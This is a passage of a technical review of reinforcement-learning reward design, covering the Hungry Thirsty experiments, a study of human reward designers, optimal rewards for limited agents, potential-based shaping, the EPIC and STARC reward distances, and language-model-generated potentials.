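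| (−0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.1) | 0.85 | 22,000 | 96,000 (γ = 0.8) |
| (−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.91 | 18,000 | among the top three (γ = 0.5) |
| (−1, −1, −1, 0.1) | 1.01 | 13,000 | 94,000 (γ = 0.8) |
| (−1, −1, 0.5, −0.5) | 1.67 | 5,000 | 93,000 (γ = 0.5) |

Booth and colleagues retested these six reward functions because they had produced extreme results, so the sample isn't typical. Even so, with γ = 0.99 the score falls steadily as the relative penalty grows, although all six have the same optimal behaviour.

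The likely reason is that the initial Q-values are far too optimistic. With a penalty of 1 and γ = 0.99, never eating has a value of −100, but the Q-table starts near zero. At a learning rate of 0.05, each update removes only 0.05 per cent of an offset that all entries share. The agent can reach about 450 entries, so 400,000 training steps allow about 900 updates for each. If the agent spread its updates evenly, more than 60 per cent of the offset would remain at the end. With γ = 0.5, never eating has a value of only −2, and each update removes 2.5 per cent of the offset.

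Q-learning can do just as badly with no penalty. In Singh and colleagues' original experiment, agents did very poorly when they got a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise, presumably because their starting values weren't optimistic. But PPO and A2C, which don't choose actions from a Q-table, did better with (0, 0, 1, 1) than with any of the other 106 reward functions.

### Thirty designers at work

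To see how people design rewards, Booth and colleagues gave 30 participants an hour to train the best agent they could on Hungry Thirsty. The participants chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings. All had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research, and most were doctoral students. After 12 participants struggled with the original grid, the rest used a 4-by-4 grid.

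Every available algorithm could learn from the plain task score, but 97 per cent of participants added further rewards or penalties. Of the submitted reward functions, 83 per cent had an optimal policy that achieved the best task score when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 per cent did when the two were in opposite corners.

One participant chose (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1), which gives 0.5 for every step on which the agent is hungry but not thirsty. On the small grid, the walk from water to food can take three steps or nine. The agent goes three steps without becoming thirsty 73 per cent of the time, but nine steps only 39 per cent of the time. When the walk takes nine steps, the agent therefore gets more reward by staying at the water and never eating.

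Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the four conditions from worst to best and assigned numbers to match. Only 30 per cent mentioned that the agent would add up its rewards over time. A condition that seems only moderately good can still yield more total reward than the goal if the agent can remain in it.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68 per cent of participants overfitted their reward function to their algorithm or settings. They counted participants as overfitting if they had tried and rejected a reward function that scored at least 20,000 higher than their final choice with DDQN, PPO or A2C. One participant rejected a reward function that scored 138,000 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,000.

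This test is strict, because the final choice fails if it does worse with just one of the three algorithms, regardless of which algorithm the participant chose. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms, the share fell to 46 per cent. Even this average includes algorithms that don't matter to a designer who will only ever use one.

### The best reward for a limited agent

Singh and colleagues aim to fit the reward to the learner. They fix an agent, a range of environments and a score for everything the agent does in its lifetime. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected score when this agent learns from it. It can differ from the score. In their version of Hungry Thirsty, the best of 3,240 reward functions was (−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5), which penalises thirst although only eating counts towards the score. With a much larger penalty for thirst,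 agents drank too often and ate too little.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that such differences help because real agents are limited. In one experiment, a simulated bird searches three corridors for a worm. Whenever it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can't see the worm until it is on the same square. It can plan any number of steps ahead, but it assumes that its current observation contains everything relevant, so it doesn't remember which corridors it has already searched.

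Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a reward for eating and a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since it last took that action in that state. They then searched for the best weights, which were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the bonus.

| Agent | Average number of worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 2 |
| Acting at random | 1,200 |
| Rewarded for eating and for actions not taken recently | 14,900 |
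| Able to keep track of where the worm could be | 23,100 |

A potential based on the bird's observations couldn't have achieved this. The bird finds the best policy for its own model of the task, and this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policies of any MDP, including a mistaken model, so the bird's plans would have stayed the same.

In another version, the bird could see the worm but planned only a few steps ahead. A potential that rises towards the worm would help such a bird by favouring plans that end closer to it. Sorg and colleagues used the bonus for neglected actions here too, and at some planning depths it helped as much as planning two steps further. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, no reward function worked better than rewarding it only for eating.

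A reward function that makes up for an agent's weakness can carry over to other tasks. For an agent whose model was wrong in some places, Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for going where its predictions failed. With one set of rounded weights, the agent collected at least 97 per cent of the best possible score in both of two grid worlds, compared with 15 and 41 per cent when it was rewarded only for eating.

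All these reward functions depend on the agent's limits, so a designer who improves the agent has to choose the reward again. Sorg, Lewis and Singh automate part of this work in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010) by adjusting the reward while the agent runs.

### Defining the task first

Dai and Walter prefer to keep the goal fixed. They note that an accurate reward is often easy to write if it is sparse, such as a reward for capturing the king in chess, but agents find it hard to learn from. A denser reward gives more feedback but is harder to get right. They therefore advise designers to write a reward that expresses the task accurately, and to add knowledge meant to speed up learning only as a potential function.

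Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining the reward twice, once as part of the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. They don't require the two rewards to differ only by a potential.

Following Dai and Walter's advice would have prevented the most common mistake in the study. To encourage drinking, a designer could give a potential of 0.5 to every state in which the agent isn't thirsty. The agent would then gain almost 0.5 when it drinks and lose 0.5 when its thirst returns. It can't get a net gain from the potential by staying at the water, so the designer can set the potential too high without changing the best policy.

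According to Gupta and colleagues, potential-based shaping is rare in practice, and most applications use hand-made rewards that may change the optimal policy. Dai and Walter acknowledge that a helpful potential generally isn't easy to find. In a large class of tasks, even the best potential can at most halve the maximum expected hitting cost.

Some useful rewards also don't fit the formula. The bird's bonus, for example, depends on what the bird did earlier as well as its current state. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing ways of turning complex exploration bonuses into potentials and proposes an alternative in which the added reward also depends on the action.

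Dai and Walter's advice is safest when the agent can eventually learn the task and the designer can judge progress from the current state. If the agent can't represent the task properly, as with the bird, a reward for a different goal may work far better. The designer must still evaluate the agent by the original score, because increasing the new reward may not increase that score.

### What reward metrics leave out

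A designer who has both a task reward and a tuned version of it can compare them without training an agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance for this purpose called EPIC. It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + the average of [ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where S, A and S′ are randomly chosen states and actions. Adding a potential to the reward changes the terms in this expression by amounts that cancel, so all shaped versions of a reward give the same result. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

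EPIC doesn't use the task's transition probabilities, so it can detect differences between rewards that would matter only in another environment. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards in a 3-by-3 grid that have the same optimal policies when every move succeeds. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.27, because their optimal policies differ when moves can fail. The distance between a sparse reward and a dense one in the same grid was zero.

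In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) developed a family of distances that do use the transition probabilities. These distances also ignore any redistribution of reward between an action's possible next states, so they are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives upper and lower limits on the most a designer could lose by optimising one reward instead of the other.

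EPIC and STARC distances can't show which of two equivalent rewards is easier to learn from. In Hungry Thirsty, doubling the reward (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5) and subtracting 0.9 gives (−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1), so the distance between the two is zero under both measures. With γ = 0.99, Q-learning agents scored 98,000 with one and 18,000 with the other. The STARC distance between a goal reward and a discounted step penalty is also zero, although Q-learning can take exponentially longer with the goal reward.

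The distances are more useful for checking whether a tuned reward still expresses the task. A reward that makes it optimal to drink forever would have a distance above zero from the task score, but so would the bird's best reward, which worked thousands of times better for that agent than a reward only for eating.

A measure such as the subjective discount is meant to predict learning speed, but it depends only on the reward and the task, not on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues point out that Sowerby and colleagues tested their rewards for fast learning mostly on a single Q-learning algorithm with fixed settings. The agents may therefore have learned quickly because the rewards suited that algorithm and its settings.

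### Potentials written by language models

Language models could make potentials easier to find. In *Text2Reward* and *Eureka*, a language model writes a complete reward function as code, which may change the optimal policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses the model's judgement only as a potential. The language model divides a task into subgoals, such as picking up a key, and estimates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential is this estimate multiplied by a constant.

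They argue that the optimal policies stay the same however wrong the estimates are. They tested this in a task with three states, where the best policy didn't change even when the potentials were 20 times as large as the task's rewards.

Their formula needs two corrections for the guarantee to hold in general. For a step from s to s′ with subgoal g, the extra reward is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g). If the agent then switches to subgoal g′, the next step subtracts Φ(s′, g′) instead of Φ(s′, g), and the terms no longer cancel. An agent that completes a subgoal with an estimate near 1 and starts another near 0 therefore keeps a bonus. Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), restores the cancellation. But completing a subgoal then lowers the potential from about 1 to 0, so the designer also has to raise the potential for each completed subgoal, as Ng, Harada and Russell did in their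 task with flags.

The potential must also be zero at final states. One version of the three-state test used a potential of 1 everywhere, including the final state. This changed the optimal value from 0.90 to 0.71, when it should have become −0.10, although the best policy happened to stay the same.

The guarantee doesn't cover learning speed, and Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount. They haven't yet measured the effect, because they switched the shaping off in their only training experiment. It would have required about two calls to the language model per step and taken weeks on their hardware.

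That experiment tested only the subgoals, in a small grid where the agent has to find a key and open a door. Agents given subgoals succeeded 9 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent for ordinary PPO. With three short runs each, the difference could be due to chance. The language model had written subgoals such as "Turn left to face east again", which the program that detected completed subgoals didn't recognise. So the agents stayed on their first subgoal throughout, and a potential based on progress towards it would have given them no guidance about the rest of the task.
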